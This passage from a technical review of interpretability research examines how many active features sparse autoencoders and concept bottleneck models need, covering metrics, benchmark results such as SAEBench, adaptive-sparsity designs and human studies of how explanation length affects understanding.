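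De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that even a tight limit doesn't eliminate leakage, because CBMs with random words still do far better than guessing. Turning the scores into yes-or-no values would remove the differences in degree. Stammer and colleagues found that their method can work with such values, but usually needs more concepts to reach the same accuracy.

### Scoring accuracy, sparsity and correct concepts together

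Accuracy and concept counts can't reveal whether the concepts in an explanation are true of the image. Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, check this on datasets in which people have marked the concepts in each image. They combine three numbers between 0 and 1. Sparsity $S$ is the share of all concepts that are inactive for an image, precision $P$ is the share of the active concepts that the annotators marked as present, and $A$ is accuracy. Clarity is their harmonic mean:

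$$\text{Clarity} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{S} + \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{A}}$$

The smallest of the three numbers affects Clarity the most. A model with 99% sparsity, 99% accuracy and 1% precision has an ordinary average of 0.66 but a Clarity of 0.03.

The table shows results for the bird images, which have 312 possible concepts. Some models had a concept layer trained on the human labels, and others used CLIP's similarity between the image and each concept's name. In the rows marked "learned", the model also learned which concepts to switch on for each image.

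| Source of concept scores | Choice of active concepts | Active per image | Accuracy | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | Learned (Bernoulli method) | 11 | 77.5% | 54% | 0.72 |
| Human labels | 16 highest scores | 16 | 47.8% | 68% | 0.56 |
| Human labels | 64 highest scores | 64 | 70.8% | 38% | 0.52 |
| CLIP | Learned (Bernoulli method) | 14 | 76.4% | 18% | 0.38 |
| CLIP | Learned (L0 method) | 51 | 83.2% | 15% | 0.33 |

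The most accurate model has the lowest precision. Switching on nearly all 312 concepts gives a precision of about 10%, so a model with 15% precision is only slightly better than choosing concepts at random. About eight of its 51 active concepts are correct. Panousis and Marcos call the freedom to gain accuracy from wrong concepts "flexibility" and treat it as a form of leakage. The selection step may be one source of this leakage, since it works directly from CLIP's image vector and is trained on the class labels. The set of active concepts could then reveal the species even if the concepts' names are wrong.

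Choosing the concepts with the highest scores finds ones that are more often present, but many of them probably apply to too many species to tell one from another. With 16 concepts, this method is 30 points less accurate than learned selection with 11.

Some of the precision figures are hard to interpret. LF-CBM scores 0.06%, far below the 10% expected from random choice, which suggests a problem in matching its concepts to the labels rather than merely poor concepts. The labels are also unreliable. De Santis and colleagues point out that a single non-expert marked each concept in the bird images and that distinctions such as "red belly" and "rufous belly" are subjective.

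Panousis and Marcos showed 50 participants the active concepts for an image and asked whether the model had classified it correctly. They averaged the answers into a trust score for each of eight models. Trust rose with Clarity (a correlation of 0.97) and with precision alone (0.94), but not with accuracy (−0.47, which with eight models could be chance). The score measures how much participants believed the models, not how often their judgments were correct.

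Clarity depends little on the length of an explanation. Cutting the number of active concepts from 32 to four raises sparsity only from 0.90 to 0.99, because both are small shares of the 312 available concepts. When Panousis and Marcos left sparsity out of the formula, the correlation with trust stayed the same. Clarity is therefore more useful for detecting wrong concepts than for choosing between a list of five and a list of 30.

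## Estimating how many features a task needs

Whether an explanation with five items is long enough depends on the task. To compare tasks, we can define the number a task needs as the smallest k that keeps a chosen share of the accuracy above chance, for example 95%:

$$\frac{A(k) - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{full}} - A_{\text{chance}}} \ge 0.95$$

Here $A(k)$ is the accuracy with k items, $A_{\text{full}}$ the accuracy with the full activation, and $A_{\text{chance}}$ the accuracy from guessing.

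By this standard, De Santis and colleagues' bird classifier needs no more than five concepts per decision, because with five it keeps 96% of the original network's above-chance accuracy on 200 species. Their skin-lesion classifier keeps about 90% with five concepts, so it needs more, even though it has only seven classes. The number of classes alone is therefore a poor measure of a task's complexity.

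### What makes a task need more features

The number of classes sets a minimum on the number of attributes a task needs. With $k$ yes-or-no attributes, we can distinguish at most $2^k$ classes, so doubling the number of classes raises the minimum by only one.

A task also needs more features when its distinctions are finer, because less of the activation separates one class from the next. We can measure how many it needs by ranking the active features by strength and finding the rank of the one that distinguishes the classes. In the earlier example, "bird" had a weight of 10, "outdoors" 6 and "striped wing" 1. A TopK explanation needs one feature to show that the image contains a bird, but three to show that the bird is a woodpecker.

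An answer may also combine several facts, and losing any one of them can make it wrong. Suppose each fact requires one feature, and each feature has an independent 90% chance of being in the explanation. The explanation then has a 90% chance of including every feature required for an answer that depends on one fact, but only a 59% chance for an answer that depends on five. Raising that 59% to 90% would require each feature to have a 98% chance of being included.

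*Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* (Kharlapenko, Shabalin et al., 2025) reports a small example of such a combination in Google's Gemma 1 2B. The study used prompts that demonstrate a task through examples, such as "hot → cold, big → small". Most features that could trigger a task by themselves worked for only one task. But the translation tasks shared a general translation feature and needed a second feature to specify the language.

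Finally, the number of features a task needs depends on how well the dictionary matches the task. With a dictionary that had a feature for "translate into French", the task would need only one feature, instead of the two it needed with Gemma's dictionary.

### Two hundred species with eight attributes or one

Telling 200 bird species apart takes at least eight yes-or-no attributes, since seven give only 128 combinations and eight give 256. But if the dictionary has a separate feature for each species, one active feature is enough. There are also dictionaries between these extremes. With n features of which exactly k are active, the number of possible combinations is

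$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

The table shows the smallest dictionary that can give each of the 200 species its own combination.

| Active features per species | Features in the dictionary | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 2 | 21 | 210 |
| 3 | 12 | 220 |
| 4 | 10 | 210 |
| Any number | 8 | 256 |

In the last row, the shortest 200 combinations have 3.5 active features on average, and none has more than five. The same task can therefore need one, two or four active features, depending on the dictionary.

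These are minimums, and real attributes are less efficient. Eight attributes are enough only if each divides the species almost evenly. An attribute that only 5% of species have, such as an unusual bill, provides about 0.29 bits of information, compared with one bit for an even split. Identifying one of 200 species takes 7.6 bits, so we would need at least 27 such attributes.

Correcting mistakes requires more attributes. With eight attributes, a single wrong score usually produces the combination of another species. To correct any single mistake, each species needs its own combination and every combination that differs from it in one attribute reserved for it. With 11 attributes, 200 species need 200 × 12 = 2,400 combinations, more than the 2,048 available. With 12, they need 200 × 13 = 2,600 of the 4,096 available, so at least 12 attributes are necessary.

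The dictionary with one feature per species gives the shortest but least informative explanation. The feature "red-breasted merganser" names the answer without showing what the classifier based it on.

### How many features hold one concept

A k-sparse probe can measure how well a dictionary matches a task. *A is for Absorption* (2024) defines it as a linear probe that uses only the k neurons or SAE features that together classify best. We call this k the probe's size to avoid confusion with an SAE's k. Wes Gurnee and colleagues used these probes in 2023 to find neurons that respond to a particular context, and Gao and colleagues later adapted them to SAE features.

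Suppose a dictionary has no feature for "bird" but has features for "gull", "woodpecker" and "wren", and each covers a different third of the bird images without any false alarms. A probe with one feature then finds a third of the birds and has an F1 score of 0.5. With two features the score is 0.8, and with three it is 1. If the dictionary had a single "bird" feature, a probe with one feature would score 1.

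The estimate also depends on how researchers choose the features. *A is for Absorption* trains a probe on all features with an L1 penalty and keeps those with the largest weights. Karvonen and colleagues instead compare each feature's average strength on positive and negative examples, as Kantamneni and colleagues did. This is quicker, but it scores each feature separately and can select several that duplicate one another, so it may overestimate the number needed.

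Karvonen and colleagues tested probes that used one, two or five features on 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as identifying a profession from a biography or the language of a document. The SAE features scored clearly higher than the same number of entries from the raw activation, which scored only 0.65 at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. But the SAE scores varied little across designs, dictionary sizes and sparsity levels, so this test is little help in choosing an L0.

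Karvonen and colleagues count how many features a probe needs to identify the first letter of a word. For each letter, they start with one feature and add more, up to ten, as long as the next one raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. *SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to SAEs with 16,384 features at the same layer of Gemma-2-2B. In TopK SAEs, a letter needed an average of 3.0 features with 20 active features per token, 2.2 with 40, 1.2 with 80 and 1.0 with 160. Shorter explanations therefore spread a single concept over more features in these SAEs.

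The test can give a count of one even when the feature misses some of the words it should detect. If the feature misses 5% of the words that begin with S and has no false alarms, its F1 score is 0.974. A second feature that covers the missing words can add only 0.026, which is below the threshold, so the test doesn't count it.

### Choosing features for the task instead of the reconstruction

Kharlapenko and colleagues found that a task can need far fewer features than an SAE uses to represent it. They took many prompts with examples of one task, such as giving opposites, and averaged the model's activations at the arrows between inputs and outputs. When they added this average, called a task vector, to the activations for a prompt without examples, the model still performed the task.

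Passing task vectors through an SAE for Gemma 1 2B activated more than ten features on average. Most were irrelevant to the task, and the reconstruction had noticeably less effect than the original vector. One reason is that a task vector is an average over many prompts, while the SAE was trained on individual activations. Searching for the best reconstruction with about five or 20 features also failed to find a short list that preserved the effect.

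Their solution starts with the SAE's weights and then adjusts them to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda \|\theta\|_1$$

where $\theta$ contains the feature weights and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$ is the model's loss on the task when the rebuilt vector is added to its activations. The reconstruction error doesn't appear in this formula, so the method can drop any feature that doesn't help with the task. Across Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters and a range of SAEs, it removed 50% to 80% of the active features while keeping the task vector's effect. A cut of that size would leave two to five features out of ten.

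The method worked better with SAEs that had a higher target L0, even though the aim was a short list of features. An SAE with many active features per input can therefore still provide a short explanation of a task if we select the features for that task afterwards. However, the experiment only shows which features are enough to start a simple task, and a model may need others to carry it out on a difficult input.

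### SAEBench results from 20 to 1,000 active features

SAEBench provides the broadest comparison of sparsity levels. Its more than 200 SAEs cover seven designs, three dictionary sizes and one middle layer in each of two models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. For each combination, Karvonen and colleagues aimed for L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640, and the actual values ranged from 20 to about 1,000. All the SAEs trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, so differences in data don't affect the comparison.

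The table gives the range of L0 that each test favours.

| Test | What a high score means | L0 favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | A language model can predict from a feature's description which texts activate it | Low |
| Sparse probing | A few features are enough to detect a known concept | Middle |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Deleting a few features removes an unwanted concept from a classifier | Middle |
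| Loss recovered | The model predicts text well from the reconstruction | High |
| Feature absorption | General features do not fail on cases that more specific features cover | High |
| RAVEL | Changing some features alters one fact about a thing but not others | High, above 400 |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Deleting a class's features harms the detection of that class only | High, above 400 |

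The summary by L0 doesn't cover the eighth test, which involves trying to make the model forget dangerous biology knowledge. This test works only with question sets that the model answers well enough, and Gemma-2-2B did so on just one of the available sets.

Karvonen and colleagues conclude that no single L0 is best for everything and suggest 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They chose this range by judgement, and they argue against combining the tests into one score because the weights would be arbitrary. Someone who needs only one of these abilities has no reason to accept the compromise.

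RAVEL and TPP scores were highest with more than 400 active features (L0), which surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that features were most interpretable when 20 to 200 were active. Their advice to test new designs in that lower range therefore suits general comparisons better than a search for the best SAE for editing facts.

Their proposed explanation is that a very sparse SAE has to merge concepts. Suppose every image shows one of four shapes in one of five colours. If two features can be active per image, nine features are enough, one for each shape and colour. If only one can be active, the dictionary needs 20 features, one for each combination, such as "red triangle". Removing the concept "triangle" then means deleting five features instead of one. The first-letter counts above fit this account, but they don't show that merging causes the preference for high L0.

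Stępień and colleagues give figures for SCR and TPP at five sparsity levels. Their SCR test starts with a classifier that has learned an unwanted association, such as between gender and profession, and deletes the two features most closely related to the unwanted concept. The score is the share of the gap that this closes:

$$\text{SCR} = \frac{A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{before}}}$$

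where $A_{\text{ideal}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained without the association. If the biased classifier is 60% accurate and the ideal one 95%, a score of 0.1 means that accuracy rises to 63.5%. TPP deletes ten features for one class and subtracts the average loss of accuracy on other classes from the loss on that class.

The table compares TopK SAEs with Matryoshka SAEs, which are trained with small dictionaries nested inside larger ones so that general features are less likely to split into narrower ones.

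| Active features (target) | SCR, TopK | SCR, Matryoshka | TPP, TopK | TPP, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.100 | 0.178 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| 40 | 0.108 | 0.195 | 0.022 | 0.044 |
| 80 | 0.101 | 0.203 | 0.026 | 0.065 |
| 160 | 0.114 | 0.210 | 0.065 | 0.095 |
| 320 | 0.131 | 0.210 | 0.174 | 0.178 |

TPP rises steeply with the number of active features, in agreement with SAEBench, while SCR changes much less. For SCR, dictionary design matters more than L0. The Matryoshka SAE scores higher with 20 active features than the TopK SAE with 320. The scores have no error bars, so small differences between neighbouring rows may be noise.

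Most SAE designs did worse on SCR as the dictionary grew from 4,000 to 65,000 features, even when Karvonen and colleagues varied the number of deleted features. This may be because a larger dictionary divides a concept into more parts. Matryoshka SAEs generally improved as the dictionary grew, but this advantage didn't appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents concepts like professions less clearly.

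### A harder task or a different test

SAEBench shows that different tests favour different sparsity levels, but it doesn't show that harder tasks need more features. Its tasks include predicting text, detecting a profession and changing the country a model associates with a city, and these have no common scale of difficulty.

To measure the effect of difficulty, we would keep the images, the layer and the dictionary fixed and change only the question. We could ask whether an image shows a bird, then which of 20 families it belongs to, then which of 200 species. For each question, we would find the smallest k that keeps 95% of the above-chance accuracy. To vary the number of facts, we could ask about the bird's colour, then about its colour and its bill, and so on. Repeating the test with a second dictionary would show how much of the result depends on the task and how much on the available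 features.

Two results described earlier suggest that difficulty raises the number of features needed, but neither gives a rule for predicting that number from a description of the task. Stammer and colleagues' classifier needed far more concepts for a difficult picture of a polar bear than for a picture of a gorilla. The task and dictionary were the same, although the required confidence was slightly higher for the polar bear. In Ma and colleagues' theory, k must grow almost in proportion to the number of directions over which the relevant information is spread.

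### Differences between layers

The same number of active features can be enough at one layer of a network and too few at another. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied this in diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked tokens over several rounds instead of from left to right. They trained TopK SAEs with about 16,000 features at six layers of two such models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and varied the number of active features (L0) at each layer.

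In LLaDA-8B, explained variance rose with the number of active features (L0) at every layer. Early and middle layers reached high values with a moderate number, while deeper layers typically needed more. Very sparse SAEs in deep layers also tended to change the model's loss more. Wang and colleagues divide the error by the squared length of the activation without first subtracting the average activation, which weakens the comparison between layers. An SAE that always returned the average would score above zero, by an amount that depends on the layer.

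At early layers with a small L0, replacing the activations with reconstructions sometimes lowered the loss. The effect was absent or much weaker in Qwen-2.5-7B, a comparable left-to-right model. Explained variance was lower at these settings than with more active features, so the reconstruction had changed the activation in a way that happened to help. If we used only the loss to choose the number of features, we could mistakenly conclude that a very short explanation preserves everything important.

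Not every model needs more features in its deeper layers. As described earlier, reconstructions did less harm in the deeper layers of Llama-3-8B, and He and colleagues found the same in Qwen3-1.7B after the first few layers. Later layers can amplify an early error, so an early layer may need more features to preserve the model's predictions even if it needs fewer to explain the variance. This can't explain all of the disagreement, because Wang and colleagues also found larger changes in loss at deep layers. The studies also used different models, SAE designs and training data.

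A number of features that works at one layer may not work at another. If a layer's activation doesn't contain the information a task needs, using more features from that layer won't provide it. Kharlapenko and colleagues' task vectors had the strongest effects in the middle layers and weaker effects in earlier and later ones.

### Varying the number of features by input

Using more features for some inputs than for others can reduce the total error without changing the average number of features. Suppose a plain photograph of a bird has features with weights 10, 1, 1 and 1, a crowded street scene has features with weights 6, 5, 4 and 3, and all the features have orthogonal directions. Keeping the two largest features for each image leaves squared errors of 2 and 25, a total of 27. Keeping one for the bird and three for the street scene leaves squared errors of 3 and 9, a total of 12.

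Several SAE designs allow this. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty can activate a different number of features on each input. So can JumpReLU SAEs, the type He and colleagues used, which learn a separate threshold for each feature. BatchTopK keeps the strongest features across a whole batch of inputs. In the example, it would keep the weights 10, 6, 5 and 4, which gives the photograph one feature and the street three, without measuring how complex the images are.

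Yao, Zhang and Du (2025), in *AdaptiveK*, set the number from an explicit measure of complexity. GPT-4.1-mini rated 250,000 texts from 0 to 10 on qualities such as vocabulary, syntax and density of ideas. A linear probe then learned to predict the rating from the model's activation at the last token. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with the ratings in Pythia-70M and up to 0.81 in Gemma-2-2B. The predicted rating c determines k through a fixed S-shaped curve between 20 and 320. The examples in the paper match

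$$k = 20 + \frac{300}{1 + e^{-0.6\,(c-5)}}$$

which gives 34 features at a rating of 0, 170 at 5 and 306 at 10.

Errors in the probe have a large effect on k. The probe's typical error for Pythia-70M was 1.4 points, enough to change k from 170 to about 110 or 230. One text was rated 1.2, for which the formula gives 48 features, but the probe predicted 3.18, so the text received 95. Another text received 298 features, but only 242 became active.

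Yao and colleagues plot the ratings against k and find that complex texts receive more features. The formula makes k rise with the predicted rating, so this follows to the extent that the probe is accurate, and it doesn't show that complex texts need more features. The better evidence is that AdaptiveK had lower reconstruction error than SAEs with a fixed k at the same sparsity. However, its training also includes an L1 penalty and a phase that adjusts the probe and the SAE together, so the ratings may not explain the whole gain. All the SAEs in the comparison were also trained on 2,000 times less data than those in SAEBench, and the ranking might change with more data.

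Two tests would separate these explanations. Researchers could shuffle the ratings between texts, which keeps the range of k but breaks its link with complexity. If the advantage remained, the ratings would not be its cause. They could also use an ordinary SAE to find the smallest k needed to reconstruct each text's activation to a set accuracy, and check whether it rises with the rating.

SoftSAE, the design of Stępień and colleagues, learns the number from the reconstruction instead. A small network reads the activation $x$ and predicts

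$$\hat{k} = \sigma\big(\mathrm{MLP}(x)\big)\,k_{\max}$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ keeps the result between 0 and the maximum, which is twice the target average. During most of the training, each feature has a weight between 0 and 1 and the weights add up to $\hat{k}$. This makes the effect of a slightly larger or smaller $\hat{k}$ on the error measurable, so the network can learn from it. A penalty applies when the average exceeds the target. In the final phase, ordinary TopK selection replaces the partial weights, because the SAE could otherwise hide information in features with tiny ones.

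This network was trained without labels for image complexity, so its estimates are better evidence than AdaptiveK's. For CLIP's image vectors, it assigned the fewest features to pictures of a single object on a plain background, many of them birds, and the most to pictures with text or several objects. Blurring or filling in parts of a complex picture lowered $\hat{k}$. Covering them with black rectangles had less effect, perhaps because the sharp edges acted as new content. However, these are selected examples, and there is no independent measure of complexity to compare them against.

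The learned numbers also did not reduce the reconstruction error. The table compares SoftSAE with BatchTopK at nearly the same average number of active features.

| Model | SoftSAE: active features | SoftSAE: explained variance | BatchTopK: active features | BatchTopK: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.6 | 86.5% | 61.9 | 86.7% |
| CLIP | 149.3 | 93.5% | 152.8 | 94.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 74.4 | 87.4% | 75.6 | 88.2% |
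| Gemma-2-2B | 152.7 | 89.1% | 150.6 | 90.4% |

BatchTopK does slightly better than SoftSAE in every row, without a network to predict k. Stępień and colleagues argue that BatchTopK can activate more features than an input needs, because several strong features may be redundant. SoftSAE had less feature absorption than BatchTopK at all five sparsity levels in Gemma-2-2B, but it took about six hours to train, compared with two and a half for BatchTopK.

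AdaptiveK and SoftSAE estimate how many features it takes to reconstruct an activation. That number can differ greatly from the number a task needs. For example, reconstructing the activation for an image of a crowded street may take 200 features, even when one is enough to tell whether the image contains a bird.

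## Testing whether fewer features are easier to understand

Researchers often use the number of active features as a stand-in for readability because it is easy to measure. But a list of five obscure features can be harder to follow than a list of ten clear ones. To find out whether a shorter explanation is clearer, we have to test how well people or language models can use it.

### Scoring the description of one feature

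People are too slow to check thousands of features, so most tests use a language model as the reader. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, use this procedure:

1. Run the model under study on 10 million tokens of text, and record where each feature is active and how strongly.
2. For one feature, select 40 passages of 256 tokens in which it is active, covering its whole range of strengths.
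3. Show these passages, with the activations marked, to a language model (here Llama 3.1), and ask it to describe the feature. One description began "The verb 'search' or its variants".
4. Give the language model this description and 100 more passages. The feature is active in 50 of them and inactive in the other 50, which are a random selection.
5. Ask the language model to predict which passages activate the feature. In a variant called fuzzing, each passage has a highlighted token, and the model predicts whether the feature is active there.
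6. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

SAEBench's version of the score is the share of correct predictions, while Quirke and colleagues use the F1 score. Both scores can make a description look more precise than it is. Suppose the language model recognises 45 of the 50 active passages and wrongly picks five of the 50 inactive ones. Its accuracy is then 90% and its F1 score 0.90. In ordinary text, however, the feature might be active in only one passage in 1,000. With the same error rates, 100,000 passages would produce 90 correct detections and 9,990 false alarms, so less than 1% of the passages the model picked would activate the feature.

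Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" was too broad but still got a high score. They warn that this problem gets worse as features become sparser and more specific. A comparison between sparsity levels may therefore favour the sparser SAE partly because random passages are an easier test for its features.

### What a score for single features leaves out

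Automated scoring tests one feature at a time, but someone reading an explanation has to understand the whole list of features. If one description in ten is wrong, a list of 50 features contains five wrong descriptions on average, compared with 0.5 for a list of five. The average score per feature is the same for both lists. It also doesn't measure how long the list takes to read, whether the reader can combine its items correctly, or what the list omits.

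A simple average also counts rare and common features equally, although a reader sees the common ones far more often. Suppose a dictionary has 990 rare features that each score 0.9, and ten common features that each score 0.5 and are each active on half of all tokens. The average score is 0.896. But if 32 features are active on a typical token, about five of them are common, so the features a reader sees average 0.84.

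### Explanations without activation strengths

Quirke and colleagues get different results when they weight features by how often each is active. They wanted to solve a different problem, that many features are clear when strongly active but obscure when weakly active. One feature in the small language model SmolLM2-135M responded to documentation in Python code over the top 70% of its range but to unrelated passages at lower strengths, so a description based on its strongest examples would be wrong for the weaker ones.

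They therefore trained binary dictionaries, in which every active feature has a strength of exactly 1. The explanation becomes a list of features without weights, which is easier to read but loses information. Suppose "bird" and "striped wing" have strengths of 6 and 2 in one image and 4 and 4 in another. The binary explanation is the same for both images, so the reconstruction is too. If the two features have orthogonal directions, the best single reconstruction uses the average strengths, 5 and 3, and leaves a squared error of 2 for each image.

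Most of the experiments used skip-transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. When all features counted equally, binary versions scored at least as well as ordinary ones at every layer and sparsity level, although they increased the language model's loss. When Quirke and colleagues weighted features by frequency, this advantage disappeared, and binary features often scored lower. At one layer, the binary dictionary contained a feature that was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no ordinary feature was active on more than 10%. These very common features were hard to interpret. Quirke and colleagues suspect that they carry the information that weak activations carried before, but have not confirmed this.

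Removing strengths had some benefits. After further training, the binary versions were 2.5 to 7.4 points better at detecting known concepts from a few features at three of the four layers tested, but about five points worse at the first layer.

In another test, Quirke and colleagues grouped features by interpretability score, keeping the total number of activations in each group roughly constant, and removed one group at a time. Removing nearly every group had the same effect on the language model's loss, but removing either of two groups with very high scores had a larger effect. Leaving out the features that are hard to interpret would therefore make an explanation shorter and clearer, but would also omit much of what the model uses.

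### Running a model on what the explanations predict

Gao and colleagues tested all the features' explanations together. They replaced each feature's actual strength with the strength that its explanation predicted, rebuilt the activation, and measured GPT-2 small's loss.

The explanations came from a program called Neuron to Graph (N2G), which describes a feature by short patterns of tokens. It takes up to 16 passages that activate the feature and finds the shortest ending of each that still activates it at least half as strongly. It then replaces the remaining tokens with padding, one position at a time, to find out which ones can vary. To turn a match into a strength, Gao and colleagues multiply the pattern's prediction $s$ by a constant that brings it as close as possible to the true strength $a$:

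$$c = \frac{\mathbb{E}[sa]}{\mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

Suppose a feature has strengths of 0, 4, 6 and 0 on four tokens. A pattern that matches only the second and third tokens predicts their average strength, 5, for both, and the total squared error is 2. A broader pattern that also matches the fourth token predicts 3.3 for all three, and the error rises to 18.7. This test therefore penalises the kind of false positive that automated scoring tends to miss.

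SAEs with larger dictionaries and fewer active features gave lower losses in this test. In the usual substitution test, more active features lower the loss. An SAE with many active features preserves more of the activation, but N2G can explain less of what the SAE preserves.

The result depends on N2G, a very limited explainer. It can describe exact patterns such as "don't stop", but not a feature for sarcasm or legal language, which a person might recognise at once. For one feature, 97% of N2G's predicted activations were correct, but it found only 56% of the real ones. For another, the figures were 6% and 5%.

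Features that were easier to describe also did worse on other measures. When Gao and colleagues increased the number of active features, token patterns explained the features less well, but the best single feature detected known concepts better, and removing a feature changed fewer of the model's output scores. These trends did not hold at 512 active features, which is close to the activation's 768 dimensions.

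### How explanation length affects human readers

The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory. An item can be a familiar group, so his argument doesn't necessarily support a limit on the number of features. For example, someone who recognises the CIA, FBI and NSA in "CIAFBINSA" can remember it as three items instead of nine letters.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, separately tested several kinds of length and complexity in explanations. They wrote sets of rules that imitated machine-learned ones, such as "rainy and grumpy or calm → dairy or vegetables", and told participants that a system used them to recommend meals or medicines to aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of the aliens to rely on, and each question was about a different alien.

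Participants had to choose a recommendation that followed from the rules, check whether a given recommendation did, or decide whether changing one fact would alter the answer. Lage and colleagues varied the number and length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts, and how often the same condition appeared. They measured response time, accuracy and how easy the explanation felt to use. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, and the pattern was similar across the three tasks and whether the recommendations were for meals or medicines.

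*How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018) reports two sets of results in which response time rose with explanation length (regression coefficients of 3.77 and 3.3) and with the number of new concepts (8.44 and 4.6). Satisfaction fell as explanations became longer. Accuracy also tended to fall, but it changed much less, so a test that measured only accuracy would miss most of the drawbacks of longer explanations.

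People also answered faster when the rules spelled out a new concept's definition each time instead of using a name for it, with coefficients of −15.3 and −11.8. Lage and colleagues had expected names to save time. This suggests that replacing several plain features in a sparse explanation with one unfamiliar feature can make the explanation shorter but slower to use. The effect is probably smaller for a familiar combination, such as "striped wing", which doesn't need a definition.

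Lage and colleagues cite other experiments that suggest short explanations also have disadvantages. In one study of a recommendation system, people needed complete explanations to understand accurately how it worked. In another, very detailed explanations from a medical system increased trust but made people rely on it too much, while short explanations reduced both trust and overreliance.

### Predicting a model and detecting its errors

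Someone who can predict what a model will do may still fail to notice when it is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) measured the two abilities separately in four experiments with 3,800 participants. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression model. The model used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and participants saw its predictions with or without its coefficients.

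Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and all versions of the model gave the same predictions. Any difference between the groups therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups of about 250, including one group without a model. After practicing on ten apartments, participants estimated the prices of 12 new ones. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its actual prediction and gave their own estimate. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high.

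People predicted the model's output most accurately when it had two inputs and visible coefficients. But on ordinary apartments, they didn't follow this model's predictions significantly more closely than those of the eight-input model with hidden coefficients. Following the predictions would have helped them, because their own estimates were less accurate than the model's. On the two unusual apartments, people who saw the coefficients were less likely to correct the model's mistakes than people who didn't see them.

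A second experiment with lower prices had very similar results. In the third, participants made their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who then saw the coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note that the apartment was unusual. For them, the harm from visible coefficients almost disappeared, which suggests that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

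Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also reanalysed the first two experiments. People who saw eight inputs with coefficients were the worst at predicting the model, deviated from it most and made the least accurate estimates. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main results. The experiments suggest that a shorter explanation helps people predict a model, but they don't show that it helps people notice the model's errors. Pointing out the unusual apartments was more effective for that.

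Neither group of researchers tested features from inside a neural network. Wong and colleagues did, but their participants saw five features in both conditions, and Panousis and Marcos's 2026 user study measured trust instead of understanding. These studies don't show whether people understand 20 SAE features better than 50. Researchers could test this directly by giving people explanations of different lengths for the same inputs, then recording how long they take, whether they predict the model's output, and whether they notice when the model is wrong.

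Using a different SAE for each list length would complicate that test, because SAEs trained at different sparsity levels learn different features. People might do badly with the shorter list because its features are worse. This problem didn't arise with the two-input and eight-input apartment models, which made the same predictions.

### How too few active features can spoil them

*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an SAE with too few active features learns mixtures of concepts. Suppose 40% of images show a plain bird, 40% show a bird with a striped wing, and 20% show no bird. The model represents "bird" as (1, 0) and "striped wing" as (0, 1), so the activations are (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The SAE has two features but can use only one per image.

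With the correct features, the SAE reconstructs plain birds perfectly and loses the striped wing whenever there is one. That leaves a squared error of 1 on 40% of images, or 0.4 on average. Now suppose the first feature points along (0.6, 0.4) instead:

| Image | Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain bird | (1, 0) | (0.69, 0.46) | 0.308 |
| Bird with striped wing | (1, 1) | (1.15, 0.77) | 0.077 |
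| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The average error falls to 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077, or about 0.154. Training therefore favours the mixed feature, even though that feature adds stripes to every plain bird.

Automated scoring would not detect this problem, because it only measures when a feature is active. The mixed feature is active on all images of birds and on no others, so the description "bird" would get a perfect score. The mistake is in the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Someone who strengthened this feature to make the model represent birds more strongly would also add stripes.

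Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that this can happen with any number of features. Take an input with two active features, $i$ and $j$, whose strengths are $m_i$ and $m_j$. The SAE keeps $i$ and has to drop $j$. If we turn the direction of $i$ slightly towards $j$, by an amount $\varepsilon$, the squared error for this pair changes from $m_j^2$ to

$$\frac{(m_j - \varepsilon m_i)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

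For small $\varepsilon$, the error falls by about $2\varepsilon m_i m_j$. On inputs where the SAE doesn't have to drop $j$, the error rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, which is much smaller. A slight turn therefore lowers the average error, so training moves away from the correct features even if it starts with them.

The proof assumes an SAE without a learned offset and requires only that the two features sometimes occur together. In a small experiment with five features, however, mixing disappeared when the features were statistically independent. This may be because the learned offset in an ordinary SAE can supply the average amount of a missing feature. When two features occurred together more often than chance, each took on some of the other's direction. When they rarely occurred together, each took on a negative amount of the other's direction, so a feature for French poetry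 could contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

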